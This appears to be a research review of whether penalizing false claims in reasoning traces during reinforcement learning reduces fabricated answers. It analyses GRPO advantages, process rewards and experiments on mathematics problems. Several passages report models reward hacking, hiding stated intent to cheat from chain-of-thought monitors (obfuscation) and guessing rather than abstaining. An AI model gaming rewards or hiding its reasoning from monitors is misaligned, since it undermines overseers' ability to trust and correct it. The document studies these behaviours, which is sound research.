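# Penalizing false claims in reasoning traces during reinforcement learning: does it reduce fabricated answers?

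## False claims in reasoning traces and the proposal to penalize them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Users often read only the final answer. Developers build these models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses to each question, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI describes its o-series models as trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

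Reasoning traces contain false statements, such as a wrong date, an invented citation, or a claim credited to a document that does not contain it. A false trace claim is any statement in the trace that is untrue, or that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. Reasoning models also give fabricated answers, which are final answers that assert an invented fact or an action the model never took. Some researchers suspect that models keep making false trace claims because training does not penalize them, and that some of these claims end up in the answer. They propose a trace penalty, which lowers the reward of a response whose trace contains a false or disapproved statement. If they are right, the penalty should make fabricated answers rarer.

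### How an answer-only reward treats a false claim

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose template puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Half of the reward came from a fixed rule that checked the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program against test cases. The other half rewarded correct use of the tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Apart from the tag component, this is an outcome reward, meaning a training reward that depends only on the final answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

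DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the reasoning ungraded. It avoided using learned models to grade reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. The finished R1's later training included a reward for keeping the trace in one language and a harmlessness score for the whole response, including the trace, but neither depended on whether the trace was true.

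Suppose a model is asked whether Rome or New York lies farther north, and it reasons in its trace that Rome is at 47 degrees north and New York is at 41, so the answer is Rome. The answer is correct, but the model made up the 47 (Rome is at about 42). Under an outcome reward, this response gets the same reward as one with the right latitudes. *ContextRL* (2026) reproduces a real example, a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model picked the correct option after describing the first pair as attracting, when the picture showed like poles facing each other.

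What the update does with such a response depends on the algorithm. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ responses (16 for R1-Zero), which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each response then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it scored than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

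A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it. A KL penalty limits this change by penalizing the model for moving away from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before training. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the made-up 47 and the word "Rome" in the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with an outcome reward therefore cannot credit one step and withhold credit from another.

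Four responses to the Rome question show the arithmetic. The last two columns add a trace penalty of one point for a false claim.

| Response | Reward, answer only | Advantage | Reward with trace penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct latitudes; answers Rome | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Puts Rome at 47 degrees; answers Rome | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts Rome at 39 degrees; answers New York | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
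| Answers "I don't know" | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the answer-only reward, training reinforces the invented latitude as strongly as the true one. If all four responses had answered Rome, their rewards would be equal and every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question, whatever the traces contained.

The alternative to an outcome reward is a process reward, which scores individual steps of the trace. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) formally define an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, and a step-level reward as one given at the end of each step. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process rewards, computing a token's advantage as the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. A bad third step therefore lowers the advantage of the first three steps but not the fourth.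 A trace penalty can be one deduction from the score of the whole response, as in the table, or a deduction applied to the step that contains the false claim.

### What a penalty can target

Researchers have penalized rather different things under similar names, and a result for one need not hold for another.

One target is the false factual claim, such as that Rome lies at 47 degrees latitude. To judge such a claim, the verifier (the model or rule that checks it) needs access to the truth. Experiments on false recall penalize these claims in tasks where the model has to produce facts from memory, with no passage to consult. The mathematics experiments are similar because a wrong step in a derivation is also false, though the error usually comes from bad inference rather than bad memory.

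When the prompt includes a passage, a penalty usually targets statements that the passage doesn't support, which is easier to check than whether they are true. Some unsupported statements are true. If the passage gives only New York's latitude and the trace attributes Rome's correct latitude to it, that latitude is true but unsupported. If the passage misprints Rome's latitude as 47 and the trace repeats the misprint, the claim is supported but false. An experiment may also penalize only some unsupported statements. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) scores each sentence of the trace 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. An invented detail that the evidence neither entails nor contradicts scores 0, the same as a filler word like "wait".

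A trace can also state an intent to cheat. In the Rome example, the model might write that the grader only checks the name of the city, so any figure will do. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, shows the trace of a model that was reward hacking on a task to fix a code repository. Experiments with a monitor, a model that reads the trace or the answer and flags misbehaviour, mostly penalize statements of intent to cheat. These statements are awkward to penalize because they can be true.

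Detectors that read a model's internal activations complicate this division, because they can be trained to recognize either falsehood or deceit. When developers accidentally graded the traces of production models, they had not chosen a target, so the penalty fell on whatever the grader marked down.

The choice of target matters so much mainly because it determines how a model can avoid the penalty. A model that has the right latitude available can replace a false one with it and lose nothing, since the true figure does the same job in the argument. An unsupported statement is also easy to replace, by copying sentences from the passage. A statement of intent to cheat has no honest replacement as long as cheating is still rewarded. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is then to cheat without announcing it, and Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large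 Reasoning Models*, note the risk that heavy optimization against such statements trains models to hide them.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

The literature on these penalties uses "faithfulness" for two properties, which causes confusion. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), on medical questions, and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), on small reasoning models, both use it for agreement with the evidence, and both report that outcome-only training weakens that agreement. A clearer word for this property is groundedness, which means that the supplied text supports the statement. Hu and colleagues, like most people who work on monitoring, use "faithfulness" for trace faithfulness, which means that the trace reflects the computation that led to the answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, call the two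 properties "source faithfulness" and "process faithfulness" and distinguish both from factuality.

Groundedness and trace faithfulness can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model settles on Rome through a vague association with old maps, then writes a comparison of two latitudes from the passage. The trace is fully grounded but has little to do with how the model reached its answer. A verifier that checks sentences against the passage would still give it the highest score. A penalty can therefore raise the "faithfulness" reported in a paper's headline table while trace faithfulness falls, and the table would not show the decline. Establishing trace faithfulness requires an intervention, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

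### The causal hypothesis and its rivals

The causal hypothesis is that unpunished false claims in traces cause fabricated answers. This could happen within a single response, when a model invents a premise and reasons from it to a fabricated conclusion. It could also happen over training, if each reward for a lucky invention makes the model slightly more likely to invent claims in both traces and answers. In the Rome example, inventing a claim does no harm, but it could produce a wrong answer if the question were whether Rome lies north of Milan or what Rome's latitude is.

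Li and Ng base the proposal partly on 200 questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 got right. They classified R1's errors by hand and found that most stemmed from incorrect reasoning steps. They hypothesized that the outcome reward was responsible because it does not score those steps. This evidence is suggestive at best. Because the sample includes only R1's wrong answers, it cannot show how often R1 reached a right answer through equally bad steps. Attributing a wrong answer to a step also assumes that the step caused it, which is in dispute. Li and Ng's separate mathematical argument concerns the answer reward more than the trace.

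One rival explanation is that missing knowledge causes both false traces and false answers. A model that does not know Rome's latitude will give a wrong figure whenever it has to state one, whether in the trace or in the answer. On this view, removing the false claim from the trace would not give the model the knowledge it lacks.

The other rival explanation is that training rewards guessing directly. In the answer-only columns of the table, "I don't know" gets an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer, while a lucky guess gets +1. Abstention (declining to answer) therefore never scores higher than a guess. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning systematically reduced abstention, to the point that models answered unanswerable questions. The trace need not contribute to this, since the model may guess first and then write a justification for the guess.

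All of these explanations predict that false traces and false answers will occur together, so a correlation between them does not show which explanation is right. Yu and colleagues make this point about a study of a single model in which traces with a wrong fact led to correct answers less often. The researchers had not inserted the wrong facts, so the difficulty of the questions or the model's confidence might explain the whole gap. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) is less careful. It finds a strong correlation between hallucinations in the thinking and fabricated answers about images, adds maps of which tokens the answer attended to, and concludes that the hallucinations originate in the thinking. Attention maps show what the model could draw on, but not what it would have answered after a truthful trace.

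Interventions on the trace give stronger evidence about whether the answer depends on it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the start of the trace and keeps the question identical, so any change in the answer is due to the hint. The answers do change. However, Hu and colleagues describe controlled synthetic tasks in which models gave correct answers after invalid traces and training on corrupted traces did little harm. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that better performance with a trace might come from the extra computation and not from what the trace states. The answer probably depends on the trace in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

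But even a perfect insertion experiment tests a model after training, so it can't show whether leaving false claims unpunished during training made the model prone to fabricate. The natural test is to train two copies of one model on the same questions with the same answer reward, and to penalize false claims in the trace for only one of them. If unpunished false claims do lead to fabrication, the penalized copy should fabricate fewer answers, including on questions it never saw in training. If missing knowledge causes both the false claims and the fabricated answers, the trace should change, perhaps by becoming vaguer, while the answers stay about as bad. If rewarded guessing causes the fabrication, it should persist, because guesses still earn reward.

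Real penalties have effects that complicate this picture. In the table, the trace penalty moves "I don't know" from −1 to 0, although the reward for answers is unchanged. Fabricated answers could then fall because abstaining has become more rewarding relative to guessing, which would fit the guessing explanation rather than the causal hypothesis. A verifier that has the facts also passes some of them to the model, since penalizing 47 degrees but not 42 teaches it geography it didn't know. And a trace may be free of false claims only because the model has stopped writing down the premises it uses. A drop in fabricated answers is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy and abstention rates, and some evidence about whether the reasoning itself changed.

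Yu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to the end of August 2026, list a closely related experiment as still missing. They want researchers to test whether rewards favour answering over abstaining by randomly assigning reward schemes to copies of one base model, keeping the data, training budget, optimization and evaluation identical, and repeating the experiment over several random seeds.

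## What theory predicts when a false step is penalized

A trace penalty works by changing the rewards within a group of responses, so we can predict much of its effect with simple arithmetic before training a model.

### Five responses to one question

In this example, the model samples five responses to the earlier question of whether Rome or New York is farther north. In one, the model relies on a false belief without writing it down, a case the earlier table left out. The outcome reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and the trace penalty subtracts 1 if the trace contains a false statement.

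| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with trace penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, stated false step: puts Rome at 47 degrees | 1 | +0.82 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Right answer, true trace: puts Rome at 42 degrees | 1 | +0.82 | 1 | +1.07 |
| Right answer, unstated false belief: takes Rome to be at 47 degrees, but writes only that it lies farther north | 1 | +0.82 | 1 | +1.07 |
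| Wrong answer, no false step: notes that New York has colder winters | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Wrong answer, stated false step: puts Rome at 39 degrees | 0 | −1.22 | −1 | −1.60 |

With the outcome reward alone, the mean reward is 0.6 and every right answer gets an advantage of +0.82, however the model reached it. The penalty lowers the mean to 0.2 and raises the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.75. The advantage of the lucky response that puts Rome at 47 degrees falls to −0.27, so training now makes that response less likely. All its tokens share that advantage, so training also makes its correct latitude for New York and its correct answer less likely.

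The effect depends on the size of the penalty. If it subtracts $\lambda$ instead of 1, the group mean is $(3-2\lambda)/5$, and the lucky response scores above the mean whenever $\lambda$ is less than 2/3. With a penalty of half a point, training would therefore still reinforce the invented latitude, but more weakly. A penalty above 1.5 is too large, because it pushes the mean below zero and gives the wrong answer with no false step a positive advantage. These thresholds are specific to this group, but any group with this mixture of responses has a similar trade-off.

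No value of $\lambda$ gives different rewards to the two responses at +1.07. The verifier checks only the text, and the response that leaves the belief unstated contains no false claims. The penalty discourages writing "47 degrees" but does not favor replacing the figure over omitting it.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived a result that shows what happens to such a tie. For right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy at each round of GRPO is

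$$\pi_{\text{new}}(o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\, e^{A(o)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)$ is the probability of response $o$ under the reference copy and $A(o)$ is its advantage. The same derivation works with three reward levels instead of two. Two responses with equal advantages get multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays what it was in the reference copy.

Suppose the model always answers this question correctly, and before training it states the false latitude in 60% of its responses, relies on it without stating it in 30%, and gives the true latitude in 10%. If a penalty is strong enough to eliminate the stated falsehood, the other two kinds of response keep their three-to-one ratio and rise to 75% and 25%. The rate of false claims in the trace falls from 60% to zero, but the share of responses that rely on the false belief falls only from 90% to 75%.

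Mroueh's formula assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Lowering the probability of "47" might raise the probability of "42" in the same position, or it might make the model less likely to give latitudes at all. The formula shows only that the reward itself doesn't determine which of these happens.

### What the outcome reward already does

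Other questions can break the tie. If the model is asked whether Rome is north of Milan, which is at about 45 degrees latitude, and it believes Rome is at 47, it will answer wrongly and lose the outcome reward, whether or not it writes that belief down.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let $c$ be the share of responses whose trace is correct, $a$ the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and $b$ the chance of a right answer after an incorrect one. In a large group with an outcome reward only, the expected advantages are

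$$\text{correct trace: } \frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect trace: } \frac{-c\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $a$ is greater than $b$, GRPO favours correct traces on average without anyone grading them.

The outcome reward favours correct traces more strongly when there is a larger gap between $a$ and $b$, the rates at which correct and incorrect traces reach the right answer. If half the traces are correct, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the expected advantage is +0.61 for correct traces and −0.61 for incorrect ones. If $b$ rises to 0.8, these shrink to +0.14 and −0.14. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that $a$ exceeds $b$ can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to give right answers and the outcome reward reinforces the incorrect reasoning behind them.

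Wen and colleagues' training run fits this picture reasonably well. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with an outcome reward and used a separate 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the traces. Among the right answers, the share with a correct trace rose from the start of training. On the easier questions, nearly every answer was right after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once all the answers in a group are right, the outcome reward can no longer discourage the remaining flaws. Wen and colleagues list their use of a language model as the judge as a limitation.

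On questions the model sometimes gets right, the outcome reward already discourages false steps that lead to wrong answers. The trace penalty mainly adds pressure against false steps that don't harm the answer, and removing those doesn't improve it. To reduce fabricated answers, the penalty would have to help on other questions, either because the same false belief does harm there or because the model invents less in general. This argument doesn't apply to hard questions that the model almost never gets right, because the outcome reward provides almost no signal on them.

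### Five possible results

Any penalty that works at all will reduce the false claims that the verifier finds. The other measurements have to show why they fell.

| Result | False trace claims | Wrong or fabricated answers | Abstentions | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real correction | Fall | Fall, including on new questions that use the same facts | Little change | Little change |
| Abstention | Fall | Fall, perhaps along with right answers | Rise | Usually falls |
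| Shorter or vaguer traces | Fall per response, but perhaps not per claim | Little change, or a rise if the task needs written working | Little change | Falls, or stays level with fewer checkable claims |
| Hidden reliance on the false belief | Fall | Little change | Little change | Little change or slightly shorter |
| No link between trace and answer | Fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |

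If a model writes 47 when the true figure is 42, the penalty marks 47 as wrong but doesn't supply 42. The model has to produce 42 in one of its own samples before training can reinforce it. If it never does, the penalty can only train the model to write something other than 47.

The penalty makes abstaining more attractive, but guessing without stating any reasoning is more attractive still. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a false step loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a guess has a 25% chance of being right and the model states a false step in 60% of its guesses, the expected reward for guessing is 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35, which is worse than abstaining. The same guess without stated reasoning has an expected reward of 0.25. A model that optimized this reward perfectly would therefore guess without stating its reasoning and never abstain. A model that habitually writes out its reasoning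 might still learn to abstain first, because training can only reinforce what the model samples. Separate rewards for abstention change this calculation.

Whether traces get shorter depends on how the reward counts errors. A fixed deduction per false claim favours making fewer claims. Averaging the scores over sentences, as Li and Ng do, favours padding, because one contradicted sentence lowers the average by 0.2 in a trace of five sentences but by only 0.05 in a trace of twenty.

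Traces can also become vague without any penalty. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. To test whether each trace was sufficient to determine the answer, they removed the answer from it and had a second model infer it, once with the question and once without. If the two inferences disagreed, the trace was insufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a task that required a series of operations on a matrix, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate matrices. Vague traces in a penalized model are therefore weak evidence against the penalty unless a model trained without it writes more precisely.

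The same study gives the best evidence for taking the last row of the table seriously. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues cut each trace off at successive points and forced the model to answer early. Their measure of causal importance is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here a measure of how far apart the two probabilities are. A value near zero means that the model would have given the same answer with almost none of the trace. The measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and 18 tasks ended below 0.1.

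As a check, they trained separate copies to answer without a trace. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the ones trained with a trace. A penalty on false steps could hardly improve the answers on those tasks, because the model does not need the steps. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the accuracy gain from training with a trace was 0.18 larger. These were small models on synthetic tasks, so the proportions may be quite different for a large model recalling facts.

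In the table, hidden reliance differs from a missing link only in that it may shorten the trace slightly. Cutting off the trace does not separate them either, because in both cases the answer hardly depends on the written words. The false belief still affects the answer in hidden reliance, but not when the link is missing. If the penalty caused the model to stop stating a belief it still relies on, this is obfuscation, meaning that the model continues a penalized behaviour without showing the signs that the penalty detects. Researchers have observed obfuscation in experiments with monitors, in models that cheat on tasks.

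Further questions about the same fact can distinguish the two, such as whether Rome lies north of cities at 40, 43, 45, 48 and 50 degrees. A model that still relies on 47 will answer "yes" for the first three cities and "no" for the last two, even if its traces no longer mention latitude. A corrected model will switch to "no" between 40 and 43. If the answers never depended on the stated figure, they will not follow it before or after training. Several cities are needed because a model can get a single comparison right for unrelated reasons.

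### An experiment with four arms

To tell these results apart, researchers would train four copies of the same model:

- one with the outcome reward alone;
- one with the trace penalty alone;
- one with both;
- one with the outcome reward and a control penalty that has nothing to do with truth.

All four need the same questions, number of samples per question, algorithm and settings, and each needs to be run with several random seeds. Pan and colleagues warn that the choice of algorithm, data preparation and sampling procedure can confound the apparent effect of a reward. If the penalized copy also saw better data, for instance, any improvement could be due to the penalty or the data.

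Comparing the copy trained on both rewards with the outcome-only copy shows the effect of adding the penalty. By Wen and colleagues' argument, outcome-only training should also improve the traces, so comparing the penalized model only with its untrained starting point would wrongly attribute that improvement to the penalty.

The copy with the trace penalty alone tests the causal hypothesis more directly, because its reward doesn't depend on the answer. In the five-response example, its advantages would be −1.22 for the two responses that state a false step and +0.82 for the other three, including the wrong answer about colder winters. If fabricated answers still became rarer without a matching rise in abstentions, then reducing false steps in the trace would have affected the answers by itself. If they didn't become rarer, the result would be less informative, because the easiest way to earn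 this reward is to make no claims.

The control penalty is the hardest part to design. Almost any deduction changes the size of the updates, and any deduction for making claims encourages the model to make fewer. A length penalty has other effects too. *CRISP* (2026), which shortens traces by a different method, describes a recurring failure of length penalties in which the model becomes overconfident and its outputs less diverse. A better control would deduct points for randomly chosen factual claims, true or false, as often as the real verifier flags false ones. This puts similar pressure on the model to say less. If fabricated answers then fell equally in both penalized copies, the drop would not depend on whether the penalized claims were false.

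The judge that scores the traces at the end should not be the verifier used in training, because a model under a penalty can learn which false statements that verifier misses. Judges also make mistakes. Wen and colleagues had their judge check every trace several times and reported the results under three rules, counting a trace as correct if any check passed it, if most did, or if all did. A separate judge should also count the claims in each trace, because fewer errors could mean only that the trace makes fewer claims.

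The final evaluation would record right answers, fabricated answers and abstentions separately. Some questions should use facts that the verifier never checked in training, so that improvement on them cannot come from facts the penalty taught. Others should work like the series of cities, to test whether answers still depend on the old false belief. The researchers would need to run that test before training too, because if the belief did not influence answers then, the test cannot show hidden reliance on it later.

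Researchers would also have to choose tasks in which the trace affects the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that when the trace had low causal importance before training, the outcome reward rarely raised it much. But on eight such tasks, causal importance rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4 when they fine-tuned the model on as few as 64 example traces from a stronger model before the same reinforcement learning. Researchers could use a similar step before they penalize anything in the trace.

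Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues have already run something like two of the four arms, with a different target. They compared an outcome reward alone with an outcome reward plus a bonus for sufficiency or for causal importance. Either bonus improved the traces on both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. They still found a gain after removing repetitions of the question from the traces, which a model might have used to earn the sufficiency bonus. On tasks where the base model was almost always wrong, the bonuses did not reliably help, and they say this is because such rewards carry no extra information about the task. The result shows that a reward can improve how a trace reads, and even how much the answer depends on it, without producing more right answers. It does not settle what a trace penalty would do, because the bonuses did not depend on truth.

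### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng argue for a trace penalty with three theorems intended to show why an outcome reward makes models hallucinate. All three claims remain in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025). In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) say only that outcome rewards often lack factual supervision of the thinking process, which is plainly true.

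All three theorems concern a whole output that earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and they do not treat the trace separately. They could therefore show at most that an outcome reward produces false answers, not that false steps cause those answers.

The first theorem is about noise. In REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that Li and Ng analyse, a wrong output contributes nothing to the update, and a correct one contributes a step that makes it more likely. If the model is right with probability $p$, the variance of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Li and Ng conclude that the variance is extremely high when $p$ is small, but their own formula gives the opposite. The factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. What grows is the variance relative to the squared mean:

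$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 at $p = 0.5$, 9 at $p = 0.1$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$. Their proof adds the words "relative to its mean", so the mistake is in the statement of the theorem. The underlying worry is sound, because learning from rare successes is noisy. Li and Ng sample eight responses per question. At $p = 0.01$, about 92% of these groups contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from them.

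But this kind of noise does not push the model towards false answers. In Li and Ng's setup, each update is either zero or a step towards a correct answer, so the model learns slowly and erratically but never learns to prefer a wrong one. A better argument for more fabrication would start from the size of the rare updates. Mroueh shows that under GRPO a success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is about 10 at a success rate of $p = 0.01$, although a single success in a group of eight can get no more than 2.65. If the success was a lucky guess, training reinforces the invented steps behind it unusually strongly. Predicting more fabrication from this would require knowing how many rare successes are lucky, which the theorem does not include.

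The second theorem is about entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Li and Ng claim that an outcome reward forces the model to keep its entropy high, and that the resulting randomness raises the risk of hallucination. Their proof is circular because it derives high entropy from a requirement that every unexplored output keep at least some minimum probability. A learner might need to keep exploring to succeed, but the reward does not make it do so. The expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on correct outputs, and if only one output is correct, the entropy at that point is zero.

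Even if we accept the requirement, the theorem shows only that entropy stays above some positive number. A model that gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time has a positive entropy of 0.056 nats, but its answers are hardly random.

In practice, entropy usually falls. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and an outcome reward, and its entropy fell on both mathematics and unrelated prompts. They traced most of the fall to tokens with positive advantages. Reinforcing successful responses concentrates probability on them, which lowers entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this collapse a common issue with GRPO-like algorithms. In a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over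 250 steps. However, Jin and colleagues could make entropy rise by loosening a limit on how much one update may increase a token's probability.

Their results suggest a risk from too little randomness, nearly the opposite of the one Li and Ng describe. After GRPO, the model gave higher probability to both its correct and incorrect responses, and the gap between the two narrowed. Reducing entropy further worsened this overconfidence, and keeping entropy up lessened it. Such a model would state wrong answers more confidently, which could well matter for fabrication.

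The third theorem concerns a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Its expected reward and gradient are both zero, so training does not change it. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum. It is strictly a minimum, because the reward cannot go below zero, and they acknowledge this in their proof, which describes a flat plateau around it. Language models also rarely give an answer with a probability of exactly one. Mroueh proves that if the reference model has any chance of success, GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's. However, his proof assumes exact probabilities. A model that is right once in a million attempts will almost never produce the right answer in a group of eight, so the plateau is a real problem in practice.

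Li and Ng set out to explain why reasoning models hallucinate more than models without this training. A plateau cannot explain the increase, because training has no effect there, so a wrong answer that persists must already have been present. The theorem omits two processes that could increase fabrication. Training on other questions could affect the model's answer to this one, or the model could learn to guess instead of saying "I don't know" because guesses sometimes earn a reward.

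The plateau is a reason to try a trace penalty, since the penalty still has an effect when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, one with a false step in its trace and one without. The outcome reward gives both an advantage of zero, while the trace penalty gives −1 to the first and +1 to the second. The model starts learning again, but training reinforces a wrong answer because its trace has no false step. This brings the model closer to the right answer only if traces without false steps lead to it more often, which is the gap between $a$ and $b$ in Wen and colleagues' theorem.

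## Experiments with process rewards in mathematics

Researchers can check individual steps more reliably in mathematics than in almost any other subject. A program can compare an intermediate result with a reference solution, and a proof assistant such as Lean can verify each step of a formal proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels grounded in Lean to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. So when a process reward fails in mathematics, the cause is less likely to be difficulty in checking claims than it would be in medicine or history.

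### Wrong answers and wrong steps on grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two approaches using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. For each model, they also had human annotators look for wrong steps in the solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

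Their most outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. Their most process-based model was trained only to imitate the human-written solutions, without reinforcement learning. A third approach used a step scorer, usually called a process reward model, which was trained on human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. At each step the solver generated 96 continuations and the scorer selected the best. The researchers then fine-tuned the solver on the resulting solutions.

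| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answer checks | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then answer checks | Scorer trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
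| Imitation, then step scores | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show that one error rate can change while the other stays nearly the same. The models got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on answer checks had a wrong step in nearly twice as many of its right answers. Across all problems, about 15% of its solutions reached the right answer through a wrong step, compared with 9% for the imitator. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right answer.

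These step error rates are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7% if one was enough. The imitator also received full solutions, so its better traces could come from the content of those solutions rather than from step-level feedback.

The last three rows are the most relevant to a trace penalty, and they are less encouraging. Once the model had imitated human solutions and a scorer chose among its attempts, further training on answers or on step scores did not change the rate of wrong steps. Most of the improvement came from choosing better solutions at test time. Without that selection, the model got 35.0% of answers wrong after training on answer checks and 34.4% after training on step scores, but the annotators did not rate those solutions. All the training methods discarded bad solutions and imitated the rest, so none of them penalized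 a false step.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) studied step scores only as a way to select among finished solutions. For this OpenAI study, human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a step scorer on the labels. A fixed solver then wrote many solutions to each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH, a harder dataset, and the highest-scored solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the solution the step scorer ranked highest out of 100 was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, so their results show that step scores are useful for choosing solutions, but not what a solver learns when it is rewarded for them.

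### Training against step rewards

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared conditions close to three of the four arms described earlier. They trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, changing only the reward. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched the reference solution, with a deduction for overlong solutions.

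The model trained on steps alone got 63.7% of test answers right, compared with 53.8% for the model trained on answers alone. However, on 45 test questions, 22% of the step-trained model's traces were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model. According to the abstract, the step-trained model had higher step validity, but the paper's own results table contradicts this. The step-trained model wrote long chains that often contradicted themselves, probably because the reward checked each calculation separately and not whether the calculations fitted together. Combining the two rewards, with 90% of the weight on steps, raised the share of valid traces to 60%, with 61.1% of answers right.

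The validity gap is only eight questions out of 45, so it could partly be due to chance. The ten-point gain in accuracy is more reliable, but it doesn't clearly show that correcting steps improves answers. The step reward gave the model intermediate results that the answer-only model never got. The last calculation in these problems also usually produces the answer, so the "steps only" reward checked answers as well.

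Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. A miracle step is a jump to a correct expression without a valid derivation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards based either on the final answer or on a second model's score for the whole trace, which used a rubric for each problem and penalised logical flaws. The rubric reward reduced miracle steps by 71%. On the AIME 2024 competition, the share of problems with a correct answer and sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. For correct answers alone, the share rose from about 58% to 84%.

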